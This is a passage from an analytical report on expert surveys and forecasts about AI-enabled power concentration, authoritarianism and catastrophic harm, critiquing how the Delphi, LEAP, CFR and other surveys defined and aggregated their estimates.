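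The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have realised this and that the instructions should have been clearer. They guessed that most participants hadn't thought of these cases and that the results weren't badly distorted. But one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them.

This uncertainty affects the share for misuse. The war option covers only wars that developments in AI made worse, so a respondent who counted the 2050 war would have had to put it under "other". The more such catastrophes a respondent included, the larger "other" became and the smaller the share left for misuse. The same applies to tyranny. If a dictatorship conquered the world with ordinary tanks and informers, and better AI could have helped its neighbours defend themselves, the catastrophe would count as due to AI even though nobody had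 misused AI to cause it.

Another reader complained that the definition combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. The reader argued that these dangers call for opposite remedies, so their combined probability doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund AI research or try to stop it. The organisers accepted that the question combined the two, but thought this reasonable because in both cases different decisions about AI would have prevented the catastrophe. They added that they had only wanted to learn what respondents thought might go wrong, and had not asked what anyone should do about it.

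I think the critic is right about the practical use of the number, but the organisers' defence is fair for the question they set out to answer.

The scenarios also overlap, which the organisers acknowledged from the start. Maxime Riché, a commenter, asked whether the similar probabilities meant that preventing misuse was about as important as work on misaligned AI, to within a factor of ten. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a single remedy could reduce several risks. Better international cooperation, for example, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché answered that the overlap between the misaligned-AI scenarios and the two human-caused ones didn't seem very large, and that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across them.

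### AI safety leaders in 2026

A more recent survey of the same community does mention human takeover, but its questions are about resources, not probability. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field of existential risk, sent it to attendees in February 2026, before the event. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

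In one question, respondents said whether the community working on existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems. For AI-enabled human takeover, with a permanent authoritarian state given as an example, 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) answered "more" or "much more". The mean was +0.78 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), the highest for any of the problems. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight leaning towards fewer resources.

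Respondents could want more resources for a problem because hardly anyone works on it, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many thought a human takeover likely, or likelier than a takeover by misaligned AI. One said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected, and another mentioned that human takeover might be easier to explain to politicians and the public. The question also leaves unclear whether the total budget is fixed. Respondents who imagined a growing budget could answer "more" for every problem without taking resources from another.

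Memos that attendees read for the summit may also have influenced their answers. A critic pointed out that influential members of the community had used these memos to promote human takeover as a priority. The organisers agreed that some people had seen the memos and the programme before answering, but thought many had probably completed the survey first and that attendees had often formed their views long before.

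The summit survey included one probability question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. There was no separate question about the probability of human takeover or power concentration, and it can't be derived from the combined figure. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One didn't count futures in which human preferences, after reflection, still have a major influence on events. Under a permanent dictatorship, most people would have lost all political power but a human would still be in charge, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether to count it as disempowerment.

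## How likely do experts think catastrophic harm from AI power centralization is by 2030?

The 80 specialists who rated AI power centralization gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they do now. Their average was 11% if governments and companies take practical and affordable precautions. Both figures come from a Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech published in June 2026.

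Neither figure is the probability of a coup or a dictatorship, because power centralization includes much more than seizures of power, and $100 billion in damage is enough for a harm to count as catastrophic.

The full panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They read a description of power centralization as the concentration of power and resources, especially in groups "with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", resulting in "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality".

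Some of the other 23 risks overlap with power centralization, so its ratings may leave out relevant harms. A panelist who mainly feared a government using AI to spy on its citizens and censor them could have rated that under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". AI-enabled population control therefore belongs at least as much to that category as to power centralization. AI-enabled power seizure has no category of its own, so a panelist might have counted a coup as power centralization, or under weapons and cyberattacks if the plotters used autonomous weapons.

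### How a panelist arrived at a probability

Panelists began by choosing the risks they knew about, and 80 of the 272 chose power centralization. For each risk they chose, they saw a five-level scale of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The organisers had written examples of each level for ten areas of harm. The four areas below seem the most relevant to power centralization.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
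|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities | Contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
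| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Larger breaches, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

MIT FutureTech gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the risk between 2025 and 2030. Panelists answered by dividing 100 points among the levels. For example, someone might have given 4 points to negligible harm, 14 to minor, 31 to substantial, 33 to severe and 18 to catastrophic.

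The organisers also turned each spread into a single score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this expected severity is an average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. For the example above:

expected severity = 0.04 × 1 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.31 × 3 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.18 × 5 = 3.47

Panelists divided their 100 points twice, once for each scenario. "Business as usual" meant no new safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations" meant "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The organisers gave no more detail because they worried that specifics, such as a percentage of GDP to spend, would anchor people's answers. They accept that panelists may have imagined different policies as a result.

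This vagueness is a particular problem for power centralization. One panelist assumed that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and so would do little to stop large companies from squeezing out small ones. Another might have assumed that the mitigations include breaking up the largest AI companies and expected a much bigger effect.

Neither scenario is a forecast of what governments will do. A panelist's overall probability could lie between their two answers, above both if they thought governments might weaken existing safeguards, or below both if they expected strict new laws.

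Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which ran monthly from September to November 2025. The organisers didn't require panelists to agree on severity, and they report the average of the panelists' final spreads.

### The results for power centralization

Power centralization ranked fourth among the 24 risks by expected severity under business as usual. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm from each of the top five risks in each scenario.

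| Risk | Expected severity | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
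| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

The differences in expected severity are tiny, and the intervals around the probabilities overlap substantially. The panel clearly regarded power centralization as one of the more serious risks, but its exact rank in the top five means little.

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 80 answers at random from the 80 they had, allowing repeats, took the mean, and repeated this many times. Each interval contains the middle 95% of those means. It shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar specialists, but does not measure whether specialists are right. It may be too narrow, because bootstrapping treats the answers as independent and these panelists had read one another's answers.

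An interval almost 13 points wide implies that the panelists disagreed strongly. A 95% interval usually spans about 3.92 standard errors, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The standard deviation of the individual answers should therefore be roughly:

(24.8 − 12.1) / 3.92 × √80 ≈ 29 percentage points

That is a very wide spread for a probability with a mean of 18%. The spread would be about the same if 68 panelists had answered 6% and the other 12 had answered 86%. The real answers were surely more varied, but probably most panelists answered below 18% and a minority answered well above it, pulling up the mean. Readers can check the median in the study's public data. Saeri and colleagues list power centralization among the risks with more disagreement, which they attribute to the lack of any historical record from which to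 estimate its frequency.

The 18% figure is an average across panelists, who did not have to choose a level, so it could arise even if every one of them considered catastrophe unlikely. MIT's *Delphi findings*, an online dashboard of the results, makes the figure easy to misread by describing its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". That wording suggests that 18% of experts expected a catastrophe and 82% did not.

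At 11% under pragmatic mitigations, power centralization is one of five risks that stayed above 10%, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. This result deserves little weight because the figure is rounded and a margin of error of two points would include values below 10%. Saeri and colleagues say they use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes to the examples on the scale could move a risk across it.

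### Why panelists expect the risk to persist

One panelist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Their profits pay for more development, which brings more profit. On this view, technical fixes can't break the cycle, since a perfectly safe and obedient AI system would enrich its owner just as much.

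Another panelist noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, now account for 38% of its value, and that most of them are AI companies. The panelist argued that if this trend keeps accelerating, the other companies could make up only a quarter of the index's value in five years, and that reversing it would take regulation on an unprecedented scale. The panelist conceded that the rise might be a bubble.

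A third panelist described how large AI companies could keep out competitors by buying up scarce computing power through exclusive contracts, bundling their AI with products customers already need, influencing technical standards in their own favour, and suing over patents. Competition authorities could object to all of this, but the panelist expected little relief within five years because such cases take so long.

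One expert thought that AI companies with more money than they could usefully reinvest might buy up property and mines, pushing up prices, and that people might experience this as a cost-of-living crisis. Another thought that countries in the global south would fall behind because most AI infrastructure is elsewhere. The comment closest to a political scenario described three companies selling the data they hold to a government, which then uses it for surveillance.

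Saeri and colleagues say such risks persist because computing has economies of scale, access to the best models brings advantages, and commercial and political power reinforce each other. They also cite a more general argument that power is spread widely today because rulers and companies need people to work, think and consent. On this argument, strikes and boycotts would lose their force if AI could do the work and the thinking. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that such problems may call for competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards.

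The probabilities only weakly support the claim that this risk is stubborn. Under pragmatic mitigations, about 61% of the original probability of catastrophe from power centralization remained (11 divided by 18). The share was 57% for weapons and cyberattacks and 56% for dangerous capabilities, so the difference could be due to rounding and chance. Only competitive dynamics had a noticeably lower share, at about 42%.

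These reasons are good grounds for thinking that AI will keep concentrating wealth and influence, but they give much weaker support to the estimated likelihood of catastrophic harm by 2030. For example, the panelist who described how large companies could crush their rivals expected investors and creditors to lose between $100 million and $10 billion, and classed this as severe rather than catastrophic.

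### What would count as a catastrophe?

A panelist who assigned 18 points to the top level could have been thinking of a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, a permanent dictatorship or several other outcomes, because meeting the threshold in any one area was enough.

The financial threshold is by far the lowest. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of one year's output and less than 0.02% of output over the five years of the forecast. It is odd to treat such a loss as equivalent to a million deaths, and especially to the permanent end of democracy.

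The organisers originally set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after six experts tested the questionnaire, because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that. The change left a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin at $100 billion, so a panelist who expected power centralization to cause $50 billion in losses had no matching level to choose.

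The wording and the numbers in the financial column also conflict. The description of the top level begins with "economic collapse", but a loss of $100 billion is far too small to collapse a large economy. A panelist who relied on the description would have set a much higher bar than one who relied on the dollar figure.

Some panelists clearly did use the dollar figure, and in a way that lowered the bar further. In comments on other risks, they treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, so the harm didn't need to come from a single event. One panelist argued that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed the threshold, and another said the same of AI-assisted scams. A panelist commenting on unemployment noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, and thought this could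 happen even in a future that went well for most people.

It is also unclear what counts as a loss from power centralization. If three AI companies raise their prices and take an extra $100 billion from their customers, the companies gain as much as the customers lose. Someone who counts only the customers' losses would call this a catastrophe, but counting the companies' gains as well leaves no net loss, even though the transfer is the unfair distribution that the category describes.

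If most panelists had used the loosest reading, however, their probabilities should have been close to 100%, because a transfer of $20 billion a year to a few technology companies seems very likely. The mean was 18%, so at most 16 of the 80 panelists can have answered 90% or more. Most must therefore have used a stricter reading, although a few who used a loose one could have raised the mean considerably. Eight answers of 100%, for example, would account for 10 of the 18 percentage points.

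The political threshold is harder to meet than the financial one. In the column for democratic norms, an authoritarian takeover is rated severe, and only a global collapse of democracy or locked-in authoritarian rule is catastrophic. An AI-enabled coup in one country would therefore fall short of the top level unless it also cost $100 billion, killed more than a million people or met one of the other thresholds. The privacy column is less strict. It lists a "total surveillance state" as catastrophic without requiring more than one, so a dictator already in power might meet the threshold by using AI to watch everyone in his country.

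The published averages allow a rough estimate of the probability the panel gave to severe harm. If panelists had put 18% on catastrophic harm and nothing on severe harm, the expected severity would have been at most 3.36 (0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 3). It was 3.47, so the average panelist must have put at least 11% on severe harm. The panel therefore put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from power centralization at 29% or more. That range includes an authoritarian takeover of one country, but also a loss of $100 million, so the 29% is even less useful than the 18% as a forecast of coups.

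Saeri and colleagues suggest that panelists may have concentrated on one kind of harm because it was easy to quantify, and give financial loss as an example. Most of the five published panelist comments on power centralization, which the organisers chose as representative, are about markets, wealth and competition. One mentions surveillance, and none mentions deaths, coups or cancelled elections. Five comments are too few to show what all 80 panelists were thinking, but they suggest that many thought of economic harm first. Deaths seem the least likely route to catastrophic harm, since power centralization would have to cause a war or a famine to kill a million people within five years.

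The threshold should also affect how alarming the results are. In a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where a 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable. The comparison is fair if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less convincing if it is a $100 billion loss spread over five years and several continents.

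Other forecasts show how much the definition matters. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One of these defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, so its participants could have expected the same future as the Delphi panel and still given a far lower number. Saeri and colleagues also say their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, but this is a loose test. For a figure of 18%, it would allow anything from 1.8% upwards.

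### Why the 24 probabilities can't be added

Panelists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. These estimates sum to at least 180%, so they can't be added to get an overall probability of catastrophic harm.

The sum goes wrong because the same catastrophe can count under several risks. Suppose AI companies race to build more powerful systems, regulators fail to keep up, and the winning company helps a government to monitor its whole population. Competitive dynamics, governance failure, surveillance and power centralization would all have contributed to a single disaster. Adding their probabilities would count it four times. For any two risks, the correct formula subtracts the overlap:

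P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Experts put the probability of a catastrophe from power centralization at 18%, and from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 39% if the two never happened in the same five years, about 35% if they were independent (1 − 0.82 × 0.79), and 21% if every catastrophe from power centralization came with one from weapons or cyberattacks.

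The range widens with more risks. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But Saeri and colleagues think the risks are probably correlated. They didn't ask anyone how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they warn that their results don't imply a high probability of one. The GlobeNewswire press release also says the figures should not be combined into a single number, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

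The panelists also didn't all rate the same risks. Eighty rated power centralization and 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, with an unknown number rating both. Even a correct formula would combine the beliefs of two groups, and the result might not match what any panelist believes.

### The three risks that worried the whole panel most

The organisers also asked the panelists to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that they were most concerned about causing harm between 2025 and 2030. This time they could choose risks outside their own field. Power centralization came second:

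| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that AI-generated misinformation leaves people without a shared understanding of the facts. The 23.5% for power centralization is nearly twice the 12.5% that random choices would produce, but more than three-quarters of the panel left it out of their top three. Its second place is also uncertain, because the next three risks are within two points of it and, with at most 272 respondents, chance could shift a share of this size by five points or more in either direction.

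This question measures relative concern, not probability, and its ranking differs from the ranking by expected severity for some risks. Competitive dynamics is among the top three risks by expected severity but not among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among concerns but twentieth by expected severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Risks outside a person's own field may seem more important because they are more salient, perhaps from news coverage. Or panelists may have cared about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Overreliance could be an example, since someone might worry deeply about people losing the habit of thinking for themselves without expecting it to cause deaths or measurable losses by 2030.

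The two questions give similar results for power centralization, but this doesn't prove that specialists and non-specialists agree about it. The 80 specialists make up 29% of the panel, so they alone could account for the entire 23.5%.

More likely, some of the support came from outside the field. Among all panelists, 44% claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 21.6% chose it as a top concern, so at least half of those specialists did not choose their own subject. If only half of the specialists in power centralization chose theirs, they would account for about 15 of the 23.5 percentage points, and panelists who claimed no expertise in it would account for the rest.

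## Do expert panels expect more large countries to become authoritarian if AI advances quickly?

In May and June 2026, the median AI expert on a forecasting panel gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Only two of the ten, China and Russia, were authoritarian at the time. When asked to forecast without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two.

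The question doesn't ask what causes the change. An AI-enabled power seizure in Italy would count if the new regime lasted.

The forecasts come from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month.

### Who makes the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 LEAP experts answered the survey of August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The institute also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Its summary of the ninth wave does not include the number of respondents.

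More than half of those experts were economists or policy researchers, so the panel probably knows more about institutions than the machine-learning researchers who answered the ESPAI. But none of the four groups specialises in how democracies break down.

Superforecasters earned their title in tournaments where most questions were about political events a few months or a year away, because the organisers needed to score the answers. Their skill is much less certain to help with a question about 2040.

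A panel median also does not show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the first three waves, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What will settle the question

The Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which will settle the question, scores 167 countries from 0 to 10. As Our World in Data explains, the score covers elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026) gives the bands:

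| Score | Type of regime |
|---|---|
| Above 8 | Full democracy |
| 6 to 8 | Flawed democracy |
| 4 to 6 | Hybrid regime |
| Below 4 | Authoritarian regime |

A democracy is reclassified as authoritarian only if its score falls below the hybrid range. If India's score dropped from 7 to 4.5, most people would call that a disaster for Indian democracy, but the number of authoritarian states would stay the same.

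A fall below 4 would usually take either a sudden collapse or many years of steady decline. EIU lowered the United States' score by 0.2 points in its index for 2025, and the country dropped from 28th to 34th place. A country that lost 0.2 points every year until 2040 would lose three points, enough to take its score from 6.9 to 3.9. Steady decline may not be the norm, however. EIU's *Democracy Index* (2026) reports the first credible sign that the worldwide decline has lost momentum, though it leaves open whether this is a turning point or a pause.

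Using an outside index stops forecasters from reinterpreting their predictions afterwards. For example, someone who forecast four authoritarian states can't later claim to have meant four states with worrying tendencies. In the Delphi study, by contrast, nobody specified how to check whether power centralization had caused catastrophic harm.

The index still depends on judgment. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Alexander considers most accusations of bias against democracy indices fairly weak, but he thinks the indices rely too heavily on expert opinion to convince a sceptic. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* argues that existing indices also register only threats that have already materialised. A government could spend the 2030s building a system for total surveillance and keep a respectable score until it started using it.

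The forecasts for 2040 also can't be scored until EIU publishes its index for that year, presumably in 2041, since its 2025 index came out in 2026. The forecasts that assume rapid AI progress may never be scored, because if AI advances slowly, their condition won't be met and nobody will be able to tell whether 25% was a good estimate.

### How much difference does rapid progress make?

Rapid progress again means AI that can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains these results for the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040:

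| | Nothing assumed about AI | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Number the median expert expects | About 2 | Not given |
| Number the median superforecaster expects | About 2 | Not given |
| Median expert's chance of 4 or more | Not given | About 25% |
| Median expert's chance of 5 or more | Not given | 5% |

No row has a figure in both columns. The first column shows what forecasters consider the central outcome, and the second shows how likely they consider an extreme one. A person can hold both views without thinking that AI matters. For example, someone might think two is the most likely number of authoritarian states and still give a 25% chance of four or more, at any speed of AI progress.

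The institute presents the 25% as higher than it would otherwise be, which is probably right, but these numbers don't show how much higher. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and puts the chance of four or more at 25% in that case. Their overall chance must then be at least 5% (0.2 × 25%), and it would be 25% if the speed of AI made no difference. The 20% is itself an assumption. A LEAP question did ask how likely the scenarios are, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a dispute over whether the answers were probabilities.

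The same gap in the results makes it hard to compare experts with superforecasters. The two groups' central forecasts agree when nothing is assumed about AI. This fits the pattern in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, where the groups mostly agreed and experts expected more AI progress when they didn't. But agreement on the central forecast is little evidence of whether superforecasters would also give the extreme number a 25% chance.

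### Is 25% a high number?

A 25% chance is higher than it looks, because it requires at least two democracies to become authoritarian. The eight at risk are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. If each had the same chance of becoming authoritarian and the outcomes were independent, that chance would have to be about 12% per country. The chance that at least one became authoritarian would then be 64% (1 − 0.88⁸).

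Few people think the eight are equally fragile. If only two of them were at any real risk, each would need a 50% chance.

The forecast is more plausible if a single cause could make several democracies authoritarian. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 25% chance that cheap AI surveillance and propaganda make elected governments hard to remove from power almost everywhere. In that case, two or three countries could become authoritarian for the same reason, even if none looks especially weak today.

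The page for Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021) lists a forecast for one of the eight countries, the United States. The 55 forecasters put it at 7.08 on the Democracy Index in 2040, with a range of 6.26 to 7.68, and even the bottom of that range is a flawed democracy. They did not assume rapid AI progress, so their forecast doesn't contradict the LEAP one. But a LEAP expert who gives a 25% chance of two new authoritarian states has to believe that rapid progress makes authoritarian rule much more likely, or be far more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecasters even without it.

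### The reasons forecasters gave

Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states gave two arguments. One was that rapid AI progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. This argument concerns AI-enabled population control and applies most directly to leaders in office who want to stay there.

The other was that rapid progress widens the range of possible political outcomes, and that most of the added possibilities are less democratic. This is partly because eight of the ten countries could join the authoritarian group and only two could leave it. If each country had a 5% chance of switching sides, an average of 0.4 would join and 0.1 would leave, a net rise of 0.3. If AI-driven upheaval doubled each country's chance to 10%, the net rise would double to 0.6, even though AI had not favoured dictators over democrats.

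### Why the forecast is not an estimate of AI's effect

Suppose the institute had also published the chance of four or more authoritarian states under slower progress, and that it was 15%. The difference of ten percentage points would not necessarily be the effect of rapid AI progress, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from other worlds in ways besides its AI.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a simple example of a conditional question: how likely is a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election? A forecaster might give a higher chance of a crash if they win because voters tend to turn against a Republican government when the economy is already in trouble. The win would then be a sign of the coming crash rather than its cause.

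International tension could likewise lead governments that fear a war to spend heavily on AI, and also to censor the press and postpone elections. The table shows how many of 2,000 hypothetical futures, half of them tense and half calm, end with four or more authoritarian states.

| | Rapid AI progress | Slower AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tense futures | 120 of 400 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| Calm futures | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
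| All futures | 125 of 500 (25%) | 225 of 1,500 (15%) |

The speed of AI progress makes no difference within either the tense futures or the calm ones. A forecaster who knew all this would still correctly answer 25% for rapid progress and 15% for slower progress, but only because rapid progress is more common when the world is tense.

Authoritarianism could also speed up AI, since a government that had already escaped the control of courts and voters might override objections to data centres. On the other hand, if open societies are better at AI research, rapid progress would be a sign of healthy institutions, and the gap between the forecasts would understate AI's true effect on authoritarianism.

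The institute claims only that its scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. The forecasters' first argument suggests that many of them had a causal effect in mind. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, its summary of the following wave, describes "rising authoritarianism" as one of the major risks "that might come from AI", which readers could easily take to mean that the 25% is due to AI.

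LEAP came closer to separating AI from other causes when it asked about global catastrophes. Panelists forecast the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and from AI specifically. Under rapid progress, the median expert's forecasts for this century were 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. The question about authoritarian states has no separate forecast for AI as the cause.

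### Takeovers the count would miss

EIU classifies governments, so a company could gain great power over a country without changing the number of countries EIU counts as authoritarian. If one AI company ran Canada's tax office, hospitals and payment systems, and ministers became afraid to refuse its demands, analysts might lower Canada's score for functioning of government. But Canada's overall score could stay far above the authoritarian cutoff of 4 if elections stayed free and newspapers stayed open.

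The count also covers only the ten largest economies, so it would not include a general who used autonomous weapons to take over a country of five million people. If it depends only on the index for 2040, it would also leave out a dictator who seized power in France in 2031 and lost it in 2037.

The membership of the top ten can also change. If the question refers to the ten largest economies in 2040, and Brazil overtakes Russia for the last place, the number of authoritarian states falls to one even though Russia is no freer. Rapid AI progress makes such changes more likely because some countries would benefit from it much more than others. A fast-growing dictatorship could enter the top ten and raise the count without any democracy failing.

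### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has asked experts broader questions about power. The questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* takes ten to twelve minutes and covers the period to 2035. CFR told respondents that it would publish their answers in aggregate.

Its first question is how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI will be. Respondents choose a point on a scale from "highly concentrated", with two or three capable actors, to "widely distributed", with dozens, and then rate their confidence. This measures how widely the technology spreads among countries and companies, not how those countries are governed, so two democracies with one leading AI company each would count as highly concentrated.

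A question in CFR comes closer to covering the company takeover that LEAP would not capture. It asks whether AI will give non-state actors more or less leverage relative to states, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Leverage includes economic, political and military power, and the actors include firms, civil society, armed groups and criminal networks. Respondents then pick the type of actor likely to gain the most. Both questions are compulsory, so even respondents who expect all non-state actors to lose leverage must pick a type that will gain.

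Authoritarian control appears most directly in a question about institutions that fail to keep up with AI. Respondents say where this failure is most likely to cause social or political instability:

- democratic backsliding driven by AI-enabled surveillance or disinformation
- courts and legal systems that can't deal with harms from AI
- regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain control over the bodies meant to regulate them
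- job losses that outpace social protection
- some other area

Unlike LEAP, CFR specifies AI as the cause, but its respondents choose among options instead of giving probabilities. Experts worried about political power may also split between the first and third options, depending on whether they fear governments or companies more.

The word "instability" is also a problem, because a successful AI-assisted dictatorship might be very stable, with no protests, strikes or contested elections. A respondent who thinks that outcome is both the most likely and the worst could reasonably choose job losses instead.

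## Do researchers mention concentrated power when nobody offers them a list?

Some researchers do, but not many. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.9% of the replies mentioned concentrated power. In the 2025 interview study about AI that automates AI research, six of the 25 participants (24%) raised it. The second share is higher at least partly because the interview topic leads people towards that answer.

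In both studies, "power concentration" mostly means that a few companies or other groups control AI itself. Neither study counted AI-enabled power seizure or AI-enabled population control separately.

### What researchers wrote in their own words

O'Donovan and colleagues first tried to group the 3,718 replies with software, which didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of them by hand into 65 categories, and the team reduced these to 51 before coding the rest. Karanam, the primary coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

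The table shows the four most common worries and several others that bear on political power.

| Category | Share of replies | Organisers' description |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing job opportunities |
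| Privacy | 4.0% | AI compromising or exploiting private information |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
| Inequality | 3.8% | Unequal distribution of benefits and harms |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Tech companies | 2.1% | Criticism of how large technology companies behave |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | AI used to influence or control people |
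| Geopolitics | 0.2% | International competition or conflict |

The 3.9% for power concentration represents about 145 people, some of whom also mentioned another worry. The shares for all the categories add up to about 137%, so the average reply fell into roughly 1.4 categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low share for existential risk, 3.4%, as a corrective to the attention it gets in public debate. The share for concentrated power was only half a percentage point higher, a difference that chance could explain. Anyone who concludes from the 3.4% that researchers aren't worried about extinction should, to be consistent, conclude the same about concentrated power.

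### Where a worry about dictators would have gone

There was no category for surveillance or authoritarian rule, so the coders could have filed an answer like "Governments will use it to spy on everyone" under privacy, manipulation or misuse.

Malicious use is less obviously about concentrated power, because its description mentions only the public and criminals. But O'Donovan and colleagues' example reply names "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", so the coders evidently didn't keep to that description. The example for misuse is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands", which could mean a dictator, a terrorist or a careless hospital manager. Karanam found that few respondents who worried about misuse gave specific cases, so it was unclear who would misuse AI, how, and against whom.

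Rarity alone doesn't explain the missing category, because the coders kept a separate one for the lack of public involvement in AI governance, which makes up 0.1% of replies, or about four people. Either almost nobody wrote explicitly about dictators, or the coders put those replies under broader headings. The second is at least possible, since they used "Large-scale political manipulation" as their example of manipulation in general.

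The power concentration category seems to be mainly about business. Its example describes a few corporations that gain power because everyone else depends on their computing hardware, data and software. Adding the inequality category would match power centralization in the Delphi study more closely and bring the share to between 3.9% and 7.7%, depending on how many replies belonged to both categories.

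### Why a serious concern is rarely the first one named

In the 2023 ESPAI, 73% of respondents rated rulers using AI to control their populations a substantial or extreme concern. It may seem that this result and the open replies can't both be right, but they are compatible even if the two surveys reached people with identical views. Suppose ten researchers answer both kinds of question:

| Researcher | Serious concerns when shown a list | Named as the one biggest worry |
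|---|---|---|
| 1 | False information, rulers | False information |
| 2 | False information, rulers, jobs | False information |
| 3 | False information, rulers, criminals | Criminals |
| 4 | False information, rulers, jobs | Jobs |
| 5 | False information, rulers | Unreliable software |
| 6 | False information, rulers, jobs | False information |
| 7 | False information, rulers | Rulers |
| 8 | False information, criminals | False information |
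| 9 | False information | Hype |
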